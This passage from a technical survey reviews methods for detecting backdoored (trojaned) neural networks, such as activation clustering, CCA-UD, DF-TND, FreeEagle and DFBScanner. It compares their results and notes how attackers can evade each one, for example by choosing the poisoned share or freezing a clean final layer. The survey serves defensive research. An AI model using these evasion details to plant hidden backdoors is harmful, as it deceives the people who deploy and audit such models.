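The second rule uses only cluster size. A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, whereas poisoned images tend to form a small cluster of their own. For example, a defender might treat any cluster with less than 20% of the class as poison. If 150 of a class's 1,000 images are poisoned and k-means separates them correctly, the smaller cluster has 15% of the images and the defender removes it. A clean class of the same size might split into 470 and 530, and the defender would keep both clusters.

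The third rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For sample $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

averaged over the class. It is close to 1 for two compact clusters that lie far apart and close to 0 if the dividing line runs through a single cloud of points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If the score is higher, the smaller cluster counts as poison.

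The comparison of the rules used ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Seven came from MNIST, two from a traffic sign dataset and one from a film review dataset.

| Measure | Ten poisoned classes | Ten clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

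Only reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a comfortable margin. The size rule could get all twenty cases right only with a threshold between 29% and 30%, because one class contained 30% poison and two clean classes split 70 to 30. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. Chen and colleagues write that poisoning always raised a class's score, but in their results one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. They recommend reclassification, but it requires training another network, or one for each class if the defender tests the classes one at a time.

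A person can also check the clusters directly. Averaging the images in a suspect traffic-sign cluster produced a recognisable stop sign with a note on it. For text, Chen and colleagues listed the main topic words of each cluster, and the trigger word was among them.

### The original experiments

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues poisoned images by inverting some pixels in the bottom right corner and relabelling each digit as the next one, so every class contained poisoned images of the digit before it. With 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly classified 99.97% of samples as poisoned or genuine. The F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged samples that are poison, was 99.96%. The results were almost the same at 15% and 33%. With 10% poisoned, clustering the raw pixels instead of the activations gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%,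 so the separation comes from what the network has learned.

Chen and colleagues took the traffic signs from LISA, a collection of video frames filmed from a moving car, and grouped them into five types. They put the image of a Post-it note on stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. Detection was perfect at poisoned shares of 15% and 33%, but they could not plant a working trojan at 10% or less. They took the film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Detection was again perfect with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

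Chen and colleagues tested whether k-means would separate a class's natural subgroups instead of the poison. They merged the sevens, eights and nines of MNIST into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. The accuracy was still 99.9%. They argue that training did not require the network to distinguish sevens from eights once both had the same label, but it still had to distinguish fours from both. The poisoned fours stayed close to the genuine fours and far from the merged class.

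Once the poisoned samples had been found, correcting their labels and continuing the training repaired the network. This took 14 passes through those samples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train a new network. The error rate on clean and triggered digits together fell from about a third to less than 2%.

### Too little poison, or too much

All these experiments used poisoned shares from 10% to 33% of a class, but attackers can choose the share, and k-means can fail to isolate a small group. In an invented two-dimensional example, a class of 1,000 images has 975 genuine ones, half at $(-1,0)$ and half at $(1,0)$, and 25 poisoned ones at $(0,4)$. The poisoned images are clearly separate, but putting them in their own cluster gives a sum of squared distances of 975, while splitting the genuine images in half and adding the poisoned ones to one half gives about 404. k-means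 minimizes this sum, so it chooses the second split, and the two clusters are almost the same size. With 150 poisoned images and 850 genuine ones at the same points, the sums are 850 and about 1,885, so k-means isolates the poisoned images.

A large share of poison causes a different problem. If half of the class is poison, a correct split produces two equal clusters, just as splitting a clean class does. If more than half is poison, the smaller cluster contains the genuine images.

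Guo, Tondi and Barni measured both effects on MNIST in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023). They define the poisoned share as the fraction of all samples with the target label, including the poisoned ones, that are poisoned. For a class of 6,000 images in a set of 60,000, a 26% share requires adding about 2,100 poisoned images, or 3.4% of the enlarged training set.

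Guo and colleagues tested a 3×3-pixel trigger in the ordinary attack, which relabels images of other classes, and in a clean-label attack, where the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The true positive rate in the table is the fraction of poisoned samples that activation clustering found using the size rule. They set the size threshold on clean images, aiming to flag 5% of them. The AUROC here compares samples within a class, not whole networks, and covers all possible thresholds. A dash means they report no result for that share.

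| Poisoned share of the target class | Relabelled images: true positive rate | Relabelled images: AUROC | Clean-label attack: true positive rate | Clean-label attack: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.63 | – | – |
| 7% | – | – | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 13% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 19% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 26% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
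| 36% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 45% | – | – | 0 | 0.97 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.00 | – | – |

The zeros have different causes. In the clean-label attack at 7% to 13%, the AUROC is not far above chance, so the clustering itself fails. At 36% and 45%, the clusters are nearly perfect and only the threshold is wrong, because the poisoned cluster is too large to count as suspicious. At 55%, the AUROC for relabelled images is zero because the method treats the genuine images as the poisoned ones.

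The rates for relabelled images are averages over ten networks, one for each target digit. The values 0.10, 0.40, 0.79 and 0.99 are about what we would see if the method found almost all the poison in one, four, eight and ten of the networks, respectively, and none in the rest. The clean-label figures are less certain because the attack worked for only three to five of the ten digits.

Clean-label attacks are harder to detect because they weaken the method's premise. A poisoned image that shows a seven and is labelled as one has the features of its class as well as the trigger, so its activations are closer to those of the other sevens. On traffic signs, Guo and colleagues report only AUROCs for activation clustering, against an attack that laid faint waves over the whole image and changed the labels. The AUROC rose from 0.79 at a poisoned share of 5% to 0.96 at 19%, then fell to 0.87 at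 55%.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, shows how quickly an ordinary attack can exceed the limit. The attack relabels a fraction $p$ of the whole data set as a class that originally made up a fraction $q$. The class then makes up $q+p$ of the data, and its poisoned share is

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so $q=0.1$. Poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the data makes poisoned images 9%, 33% or 50% of the target class. Using the size rule with a threshold of 35%, Tamang found 92% of the poisoned images in the first case and 96% in the second. In the third, the method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the trigger worked 97% of the time. The rule's output does not show whether k-means had separated the groups correctly.

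Tamang also tested spectral signatures, a related method that ranks the samples of a class by their distance from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most. Its AUROC fell to 0.55 at the same poisoned share. Tamang doesn't explain the drop, but it probably happened because the average of two equally large groups lies halfway between them, so neither group stands out.

The size rule can also raise false alarms. Tamang did five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data that differed only in random seed. Two flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images, and the other three flagged none. Some of the networks may have separated natural subgroups, such as different types of the same animal, more strongly than others. Chen and colleagues did not see such a problem with their merged digits. On a two-class set of chest X-rays, Tamang had no false alarms and found over 99% of the poison at all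 three rates, because the poisoned share of the class never exceeded 28%.

### Triggers that do not separate

Even when the share of poisoned images is favourable, the activations may not form two groups. The 2021 survey by Guo and colleagues describes experiments by Xiang and colleagues in which the trigger was a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned and genuine activations overlapped too much for k-means, so Xiang and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds whose number need not be fixed in advance. They then blurred the images in each cluster. Blurring removes a one-pixel trigger, so the network assigns poisoned images to their true class, while genuine images keep their label. This method, Cluster Impurity, found 96% to 99% of the poisoned images, but it works only if blurring can destroy the trigger.

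The survey also reports that source-specific triggers are harder to see in the activations. The 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that whether the trigger is source-specific matters less than the poisoned share. With a source-specific patch, activation clustering worked very well when the share was 19% or more, but its AUROC was about 0.75 when the share was 13% or less.

The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained networks are harder for activation clustering to detect. They stamped some of these triggers on ImageNet validation images. For each label, they compared the silhouette score of a set of clean images with that of a set that also included stamped ones. The two ranges of scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. This was true for both kinds of natural trigger they tested, whether universal or label-specific. They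 attribute this to natural triggers using features that the network has learned for the class anyway, so the stamped images don't form a separate group.

That result is weak evidence about the other two rules, and the silhouette score was already the weakest of the three in the original paper. But reclassification would not help much here either, because these networks had no poison in their training data to remove, and a new network trained on the same data would probably have similar weaknesses. Tao and colleagues found that many natural triggers also worked on other networks trained on the same images.

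### CCA-UD and other density-based successors

In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues propose CCA-UD, which is designed to avoid both the fixed number of clusters and the size rule. It still processes the training data one class at a time, but reduces the activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which is meant to keep neighbouring points together. It then uses DBSCAN to find dense regions. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a set distance, and a cluster grows by linking core points within that distance of each other. The number of clusters therefore depends on the data, and a small dense group can form its own cluster beside a large one. CCA-UD treats the few points outside every cluster as poison.

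The second step tests what each cluster does to the network's output. Let $f_1(x)$ be the full list of activations for an image $x$, and $f_2$ the part of the network that turns activations into a class. For cluster $k$ of class $i$, CCA-UD computes

$$\beta = \operatorname{mean}_{x\in C_i^k} f_1(x)\;-\;\operatorname{mean}_{x\in V_i} f_1(x)$$

where $V_i$ is a small set of images of class $i$ that the defender knows to be clean. If the cluster is genuine, the two averages are similar and $\beta$ is small. If it is poisoned, $\beta$ contains the features of the trigger. CCA-UD adds $\beta$ to the activations of clean images from all the other classes, sets any negative values to zero and counts how many of these images $f_2$ now assigns to class $i$. If the share is above a threshold, the cluster counts as poison.

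CCA-UD's test is similar to Neural Cleanse, but it changes the activations instead of the input, and it takes the change from the data instead of searching for it. The test doesn't depend on cluster size, so it can still work when most of a class is poisoned. It can also handle clean-label attacks, because subtracting the class average leaves mainly the trigger.

The comparison includes Cluster Impurity and two methods, SCAn and Beatrix, that need some clean images, as CCA-UD does. SCAn estimates how much images of the same object normally vary, and tests whether a class seems to contain two different objects. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between the activations. The table gives AUROCs for finding poisoned samples, averaged over the different shares of poisoned samples.

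| Task and attack | Activation clustering | Cluster Impurity | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch, relabelled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, brightness ramp, relabelled | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, patch, clean-label | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Traffic signs, waves, relabelled | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Clothing, brightness ramp, clean-label | 0.90 | 0.11 | not run | 0.52 | 1.00 |

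CCA-UD is the only method that did well in every row, though Beatrix and SCAn were marginally better on the clean-label MNIST attack. Its advantage over activation clustering is largest when the share of poison is very small or very large. With relabelled MNIST patches, it found 91% of the poison at a share of 2.5% and all of it at 55%, where activation clustering with the size rule found none. It also flagged about 5% of the genuine images, which is the rate Guo and colleagues had set the threshold to allow, and about 8% on clean classes of traffic signs. They chose the clustering settings that worked best in their own experiments, which may make the results look somewhat better than they should, but they used the same settings for every task. They did not test natural triggers, and a genuine subgroup with a very strong feature might also push other images into its class.

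Other defences adapt the clustering or combine it with another method. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) clusters a reduced set of input features instead of a network's activations, so it also works for classifiers that are not neural networks. It uses OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN that copes better with clusters of different densities. The poisoned samples end up in a few clusters, but the defender still needs a separate scoring step to identify them. *SCRUB-FL* runs both activation clustering and spectral signatures and treats a sample as suspicious if either method flags it.

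### Without the poisoned data there is nothing to find

All these methods need the training set, including CCA-UD, which requires clean images in addition to it. A defender who has only a downloaded trojaned network and a few hundred clean images can still record the activations, sort them by label and run k-means. But none of the images carries the trigger, so each class splits along natural differences, as it would in a clean network.

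Xu and colleagues point out that even when the defender has the training set, activation clustering misses trojans that an attacker plants by altering the finished model. But they say it handles large triggers, two-class networks and attacks that shift every class to another label, all of which they list as failures of Neural Cleanse.

Activation clustering groups the inputs of one network, so it is an awkward baseline for methods that judge a network from its weights. A researcher can give it the poisoned training data, which the competing methods do not get, or run it on clean images, where a low score is little evidence of how well the method works. Hossain and Oates describe it as using only a few training samples. A random sample of 100 images from a class with 5% poisoned images would contain about five poisoned ones, too few for k-means to separate reliably.

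For their MNIST networks, Hossain and Oates turned all the zeros into poisoned nines. MNIST has almost as many zeros as nines, so about half of the "nine" class was poison, and the size rule fails at that share. This may also have contributed to the method's low scores in their comparison.

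## Detection without data, and what "data-free clustering" can mean

No published trojan detector appears to be called "data-free clustering". The phrase may come from a misread abbreviation. When Hossain and Oates compared running times in 2022, they listed the older methods as NC, ABS, ULP, AC and DC. DC stands for Detector Cleanse, which checks individual images for object detectors. They used DC again in a 2024 table that also includes DLTND, where "DL" stands for "data-limited". The baselines in *DeBUGCN* include DLTND but not DC.

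Data-free detectors exist, and so do detectors that cluster whole networks. A data-free detector checks a network for a trojan using its weights or its response to synthetic inputs. It would suit a model-sharing site where people upload networks without images, or a hospital that wants to check a classifier for a disease so rare that the hospital has no scans of its own. These methods still need a substitute for the images. Some use random noise or a generative model, and others, like Universal Litmus Patterns, need a collection of labelled networks.

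### DF-TND: exciting hidden neurons from noise

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced two detectors, one that needs no images and one that needs a few per class. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind Neural Cleanse.) The data-free detector, DF-TND, starts from random noise and looks for a small change that strongly excites the neurons just before the network's final layers. A universal trigger has to work on any picture, so noise should be as good a background as a photograph.

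The change consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$, which DF-TND stamps on a noise image $x$ in the same way as Neural Cleanse. With $\hat x$ for the stamped image, it solves

$$\max_{m,\delta,w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,r_i(\hat x)\;-\;\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad\text{with } 0\le w_i\le 1,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

$r_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The last term again keeps the mask small. The search also optimizes the weights $w_i$. For any picture, the sum is largest when the most active neuron gets all the weight, so the search tends to concentrate the weight on a few neurons, whereas ABS has to stimulate every neuron in turn. The formula contains no label, so the search doesn't have to be repeated for each class.

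After running the search on $N$ noise images, DF-TND measures how much each label's logit $f_k$ has risen on average:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat x_i)-f_k(x_i)\big]$$

If $L_k$ reaches a threshold $T_2$ for some label $k$, the detector classifies the network as trojaned and $k$ as the target. Suppose the logit for "airplane" rises from 2 to 38 on one noise image and from 4 to 44 on another. Then $L_k$ is 38. If no other label rises by more than 5, any threshold between 5 and 38 gives the same result. Wang and colleagues report that the target label was a similarly clear outlier in their networks.

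DF-TND had an AUROC of 0.99 on ten trojaned and ten clean networks using only noise as input, on both CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The patterns it found often had the shape of the real trigger, though sometimes in another colour or place. It did less well on weak trojans. When only 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked 30% of the time and the AUROC fell to 0.70.

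### DL-TND: two ways to change the same picture

The data-limited version, DL-TND, uses clean images and compares two kinds of change to them. For each label $k$, it first looks for a universal change that alters the network's prediction on images of every other class but not on images of class $k$, as a trigger for $k$ would. It then finds a separate change for each image from the other classes that makes the network classify that image as $k$.

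In a clean network, the two searches should have little in common, because there are many ways to make a picture of a truck look like a bird to the network. In a trojaned network, both are likely to find the shortcut that the attacker planted. DL-TND tests this by comparing the activations $r$ that the two changes produce for the same image:

$$v_i^{(k)}=\cos\!\big(r(\hat x_i^{\text{universal}}),\;r(\hat x_i^{\text{own}})\big)$$

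The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In the trojaned networks, the cosines for the target label clustered near 1, while those for the other labels were scattered around 0. For each label, DL-TND takes the median cosine over the images, or another quantile, and it flags the network if the result for any label is above a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.7 and two to five images per class, Wang and colleagues correctly flagged 82 of 85 trojaned networks and correctly passed 84 of 85 clean ones. The images helped most with the weakest trojans, where DL-TND's AUROC was 0.82 and DF-TND's was 0.70. When the trigger worked at least 65% of the time, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01.

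DL-TND does not use the size of the pattern to detect trojans, so it does not flag a natural feature just for being small. But both searches could still find the same natural feature, such as an antler. Hossain and Oates report that DL-TND raised many false alarms on their networks and attribute this to natural features.

### FreeEagle: an artificial example of each class

DF-TND has to search through all the pixels of a picture, and every step runs through the whole network. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by cutting the network in two. The first part extracts features from the picture and the second turns them into a class. FreeEagle ignores the first part and directly optimises the activations it would pass to the second. It cuts networks with up to 30 layers near the middle and deeper ones at about the tenth layer.

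For each class $c$, FreeEagle looks for the list $h$ that solves

$$h_c=\arg\min_h\;\mathrm{CE}\big(M(h),c\big)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_2$$

where $M$ is the second part of the network and CE is the cross-entropy to class $c$. The second term, with $\lambda=0.005$, keeps the activations small. If real activations can't be negative at the cut, FreeEagle also sets any negative values to zero. It runs the search twice per class and averages the two results.

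The result is an artificial example of the class, to which $M$ assigns nearly all the probability. FreeEagle examines how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In a clean network, similar classes mostly get more of it, so for an artificial dog, "cat" gets more than "truck". In a trojaned network, the second part of the network must let the trigger's features override those of the source classes. Fu and colleagues expect this to give the target label a little extra probability even when there is no trigger. The amounts can be tiny, for example 0.01 where other labels get 0.00001.

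Let $v_k$ be the average probability that the artificial examples of the other classes leave to label $k$, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the first and third quartiles of these averages. The anomaly score is

$$A=\frac{\max_k v_k - Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

Suppose the ten averages, in units of 0.00001, are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 40. The quartiles are 4 and 6, so $A=(40-6)/2=17$. If the largest average were 8 instead of 40, $A$ would be 1.

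A low score can also be suspicious. If cats and dogs already produce one high average and a trojan raises others to about the same level, the highest average stands out less. FreeEagle therefore measures how far $A$ is from its usual value in clean networks, which Fu and colleagues set to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. These values come from experience with clean networks, so the method still depends partly on reference models.

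One search per class is enough to examine every pair of classes, which helps with source-specific triggers. Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle and DF-TND on patch, blended and filter triggers. The table lists the lowest and highest detection rates across these three trigger types, with false alarm rates of at most 5%.

| Dataset and network | FreeEagle, universal | FreeEagle, source-specific | DF-TND, universal | DF-TND, source-specific |
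|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99–100% | 76–89% | 8–31% | 17–28% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 86–99% | 73–78% | 32–90% | 18–38% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 73–98% | 71–74% | 0% | 0–3% |
| MNIST, 7-layer network | 79–97% | 70–78% | 0–23% | 3–9% |

DF-TND did far worse here than in its own paper. Fu and colleagues suspect that it needs deep networks, which give better reconstructions of the input, and the original paper illustrates the method with ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues say DF-TND fails on source-specific triggers because it searches for universal changes, but it computes a new pattern for each noise image. It more likely fails because a noise image does not belong to the source class, so the trigger may have no effect on it.

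The table also somewhat overstates how well FreeEagle would work for a defender. Fu and colleagues used 30% of the networks to set a separate threshold for each row and type of trigger, but a defender would not know which type to expect. With a single threshold for all their networks, FreeEagle caught 65% of the trojaned ones and DF-TND caught 11%.

FreeEagle works best with many classes, because quartiles mean little with only a few values. For two-class networks, Fu and colleagues suggest using the difference between the largest and smallest average, but left this for later work. They also found FreeEagle less reliable on trojaned networks trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images). A scan took from 18 seconds on MNIST to nearly 18 minutes on the 43 classes of GTSRB.

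An attacker can try to move the whole trojan into the first part of the network, which FreeEagle ignores. Fu and colleagues trained this part to give triggered pictures the same activations as clean pictures of the target class, and trained the second part on clean data only. On GTSRB, this lowered the detection rate from 99% to 44% when the attacker and the defender split the network at the tenth layer, but the trigger worked only about 5% of the time. When the attacker split the network at a later layer, the trigger worked better and FreeEagle detected more of the trojans.

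### Triggers from an image generator

DISTIL, a method from 2025, returns to reconstructing triggers, but replaces the clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture through many small steps. The suspect network guides these steps towards patterns that it assigns to a candidate label. The generator is meant to keep the search among more plausible patterns, because an unrestricted search over pixels can produce meaningless speckle that a clean network would misclassify too. The generator was trained on images, so DISTIL is data-free only in the sense that the defender needs no images from the suspect network's own task. A trigger unlike the patterns the generator tends to produce would probably be harder to find.

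### What a trojan leaves in the final layer

It may not be necessary to run the network at all. Its last layer usually computes the logit of class $i$ as

$$z_i = w_i\cdot f(x) + b_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features extracted from the picture, $w_i$ is the list of weights for the class and $b_i$ is its bias. If a trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the logit of the target label $t$ must overtake that of every other label $j$:

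$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x)\;+\;(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta\;+\;(b_t-b_j)\;>\;0$$

The first term is negative when the picture belongs to class $j$, so the other two must outweigh it. Take an invented network with two features, where a stop sign gives $f(x)=(3,0)$ and the trigger adds $\delta=(0,2)$. With weights of $(2,0)$ for "stop", $(0,4)$ for "speed limit" and no biases, an ordinary stop sign gets logits of 6 and 0. With the trigger, it gets 6 and 8, so the network classifies it as "speed limit". The weight of 4 makes the trojan work, and anyone with the model file can read that weight directly.

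Training produces such weights by itself. For each poisoned picture, a training step adds a multiple of $(1-p_t)\,f(\hat x)$ to $w_t$, where $\hat x$ is the picture with the trigger and $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the target label. In many networks the features cannot be negative, so these steps can only raise the weights. Each clean class's own pictures raise its weights in the same way, but the target label has the poisoned pictures in addition to its own.

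*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) used this effect to build a data-free test that checks whether one class's average weight is an outlier, and evaluated it on over 700 networks. The test is extremely fast, but a trojan does not always show in the average weight. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) give several counterexamples in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. A ResNet18 with a blended trigger had a raised bias for the target label instead of clearly larger weights. In another network, the weights for the target label had an unusually long tail of low values, which the average does not show.

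Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore computes up to 62 indicators for each class. These include the mean and spread of the weights, their norm, the bias, and how much the class's weights differ in direction from those of other classes. DFBScanner averages a selection of the indicators into one score per class and compares the resulting list $s$ with the average list $\bar s$ from clean networks. It flags the network if

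$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\bar s_i}{\lVert s\rVert_2\,\lVert\bar s\rVert_2}<\lambda$$

and names the class with the highest score as the target. Here $\lambda$ is a similarity threshold. The whole calculation takes about one millisecond on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the weights.

Yu and colleagues compared DFBScanner with older methods on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks. They used ten kinds of trojan on the two middle datasets in the table. The dataset columns show the share of trojaned networks that each method caught.

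| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All datasets | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 40% | 20% | 21% | 27% | 22% | 10% |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 27% | 46% | 24% | 38% | 12% |
| Trojan Signatures | 15% | 57% | 76% | 43% | 64% | 11% |
| DFBScanner | 100% | 88% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1% |

BARBIE, another data-free method from 2025, caught 88% but flagged 59% of the clean networks. The low results for FreeEagle probably reflect the attacks, many of which warp the picture or compute a new trigger for each picture. The DF-TND result is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues seem to have used a version that differs from the original. They write that they saved time on the two larger datasets by running it only for the suspected target class, but the published search has no target class.

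The 97% is an average, and GTSRB supplies 60% of the trojaned networks. On the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner still caught 97% but flagged 4% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90% of the trojaned networks and flagged 7% of the clean ones. Its lowest detection rates there were 66% on a small six-layer network and 80% on VGG16. Both networks end in several fully connected layers, which Yu and colleagues think dilutes the traces in the last one.

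DFBScanner needs no images to scan a network, but Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks to choose its indicators and thresholds. In the most accurate version, they chose these separately for each combination of dataset and architecture. The list $\bar s$ also has one entry per class, so it fits only networks with the same classes in the same order. A hospital with no scans could run the calculation on a downloaded classifier, but would have no clean classifiers of the same kind for comparison.

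An attacker can evade DFBScanner by freezing the final layer of a clean network and training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. DFBScanner then caught 12% of the trojaned networks on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. This evasion lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9 points, which many attackers would accept. Fu and colleagues had found that an attacker must sacrifice much more to evade FreeEagle, because more than half of the network has to be left untouched by the trojan.

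### Noise sent straight to the final layer

A related detector, HTell, sends random numbers directly into the last block of the network and checks whether the responses favour one class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that HTell caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per network. The defender needs to see the logits but not the weights.

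HTell draws the numbers evenly between 0 and 1 if the network's features cannot be negative. When the last block is a single linear layer, the average logit of class $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]=\tfrac12\sum_j w_{ij}+b_i$$

which combines the average weight and the bias. For features that can be negative, HTell uses normally distributed numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The average logit is then just the bias, and the variance is $\sigma^2\lVert w_i\rVert_2^2$. In both cases, the noise measures quantities that DFBScanner reads from the file. An attacker who freezes a clean final layer should therefore get past HTell too, since the layer would respond to the noise just as it did in the clean network.

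### Classifiers trained on weights

DFBScanner's indicators reflect a theory of what trojans do to the final layer. With enough labelled networks, a defender can do without a theory and train a classifier on the weights themselves. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, write all the weights of a network as one long list $T$ and compute

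$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W\cdot T+b)}}$$

as the probability that the network is trojaned. The coefficients $W$ and $b$ come from labelled networks with the same architecture. A large network has far more weights than there are networks to learn from, so the method first picks the 25 layers' worth of parameters that best predict the label, and then the 1,000 individual weights within them that do so best.

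Most TrojAI competitors worked with networks that the organisers had fine-tuned from a common public model. Subtracting that model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Subtraction and rescaling together raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the object detectors in the tenth round. The method reached 0.99 on the image classifiers in the eleventh.

Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because the same position in the list of weights can mean different things in two networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network does. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights within each layer by size. In a separate competition from 2022, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on GTSRB networks. On the fine-tuned networks of TrojAI's eleventh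 round, it lowered the result for ResNets from 1.00 to 0.80, because the positions of the weights carried information in those networks.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks per architecture, and they must resemble the one under test. In TrojAI's thirteenth round, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks, and the method's AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. A competing team reached 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion. New triggers do not always cause this failure. When Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on one kind of trigger and tested it on another, using small networks that classify clothing, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. They suspect that a trojan in a network with much spare capacity can go undetected by any analysis of the weights.

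Hossain and Oates compress the weights before classifying them. Layers differ in size, so the first step multiplies each layer's weights by a random matrix that turns them into 2,000 numbers. A network with six layers becomes a table with six rows. Principal component analysis reduces this to a smaller table $X^{[k]}$ for network $k$, with four rows in the case of MNIST. Independent vector analysis (IVA) then writes every table as a mixture,

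$$X^{[k]}=A^{[k]}S^{[k]}$$

where $S^{[k]}$ contains the underlying signals, or sources, and $A^{[k]}$ describes how they are mixed. IVA extends the ICA used in activation clustering to many tables at once, and also matches the first source in one network to the first in all the others, and so on. Brain researchers use it to find corresponding activity in scans of different people, and here the networks take the place of the people. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from the sources which networks are trojaned.

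The 2024 version, which *DeBUGCN* calls TDTD, adds sources from two other factorisations. One is a simpler method related to IVA that uses only correlations. The other, PARAFAC2, works on the six-row table directly and makes all networks share the same mixing matrix. An MNIST network then has 12 sources, four from each method. PARAFAC2 was the most useful single method, but combining all three worked better.

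These methods process all the networks together, so a user would have to add a newly downloaded network to the collection before the forest could classify it. The networks in the collection also have to be similar to the one being tested. When Hossain and Oates trained a forest on MNIST networks and tested it on TrojAI's image classifiers, the AUROC was 0.66. Training on the TrojAI classifiers and testing on the MNIST networks gave 0.75. Forests tested on the same kind of network they were trained on reached 0.96 and 0.98.

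### Where clustering comes in

Hossain and Oates (2024), in *TEN-GUARD*, cluster whole networks, whereas activation clustering groups training samples. They feed the same example images to all the networks, record the final layer's activations and compress them with random projection. IVA or PARAFAC2 then factorises the activations as it did the weights. The mixing matrix gives each network's contribution to each source, and a network's contributions to the first two sources are its coordinates in a plane. Finally, k-means with $k=2$ clusters these points.

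On one set of ResNet50 networks from TrojAI, the trojaned networks formed a compact group and the clean ones a looser group, with some of each kind placed in the wrong group. The average silhouette scores were between 0.71 and 0.84 across all the datasets. Such scores show that there are two distinct groups, but these may not correspond to clean and trojaned networks, since two architectures or two training recipes could also produce two groups.

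TEN-GUARD flags a network if its sources correlate significantly with those of a network already known to be trojaned, and does not use the clusters for this decision. With PARAFAC2, these verdicts were right for 81% to 92% of networks, depending on the dataset. TEN-GUARD needs both example images and labelled networks, so it is not data-free. Noise might replace the images, but Hossain and Oates did not try it.

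Other researchers have grouped networks by their weights. Huster and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Clemens as an earlier example of unsupervised clustering. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) fits a Gaussian mixture, a model often used for clustering, to the final-layer weights of clean face-recognition networks and flags a network as trojaned if its weights don't fit. This method needs no trojaned examples, but the defender has to train the clean networks on a clean version of the dataset.

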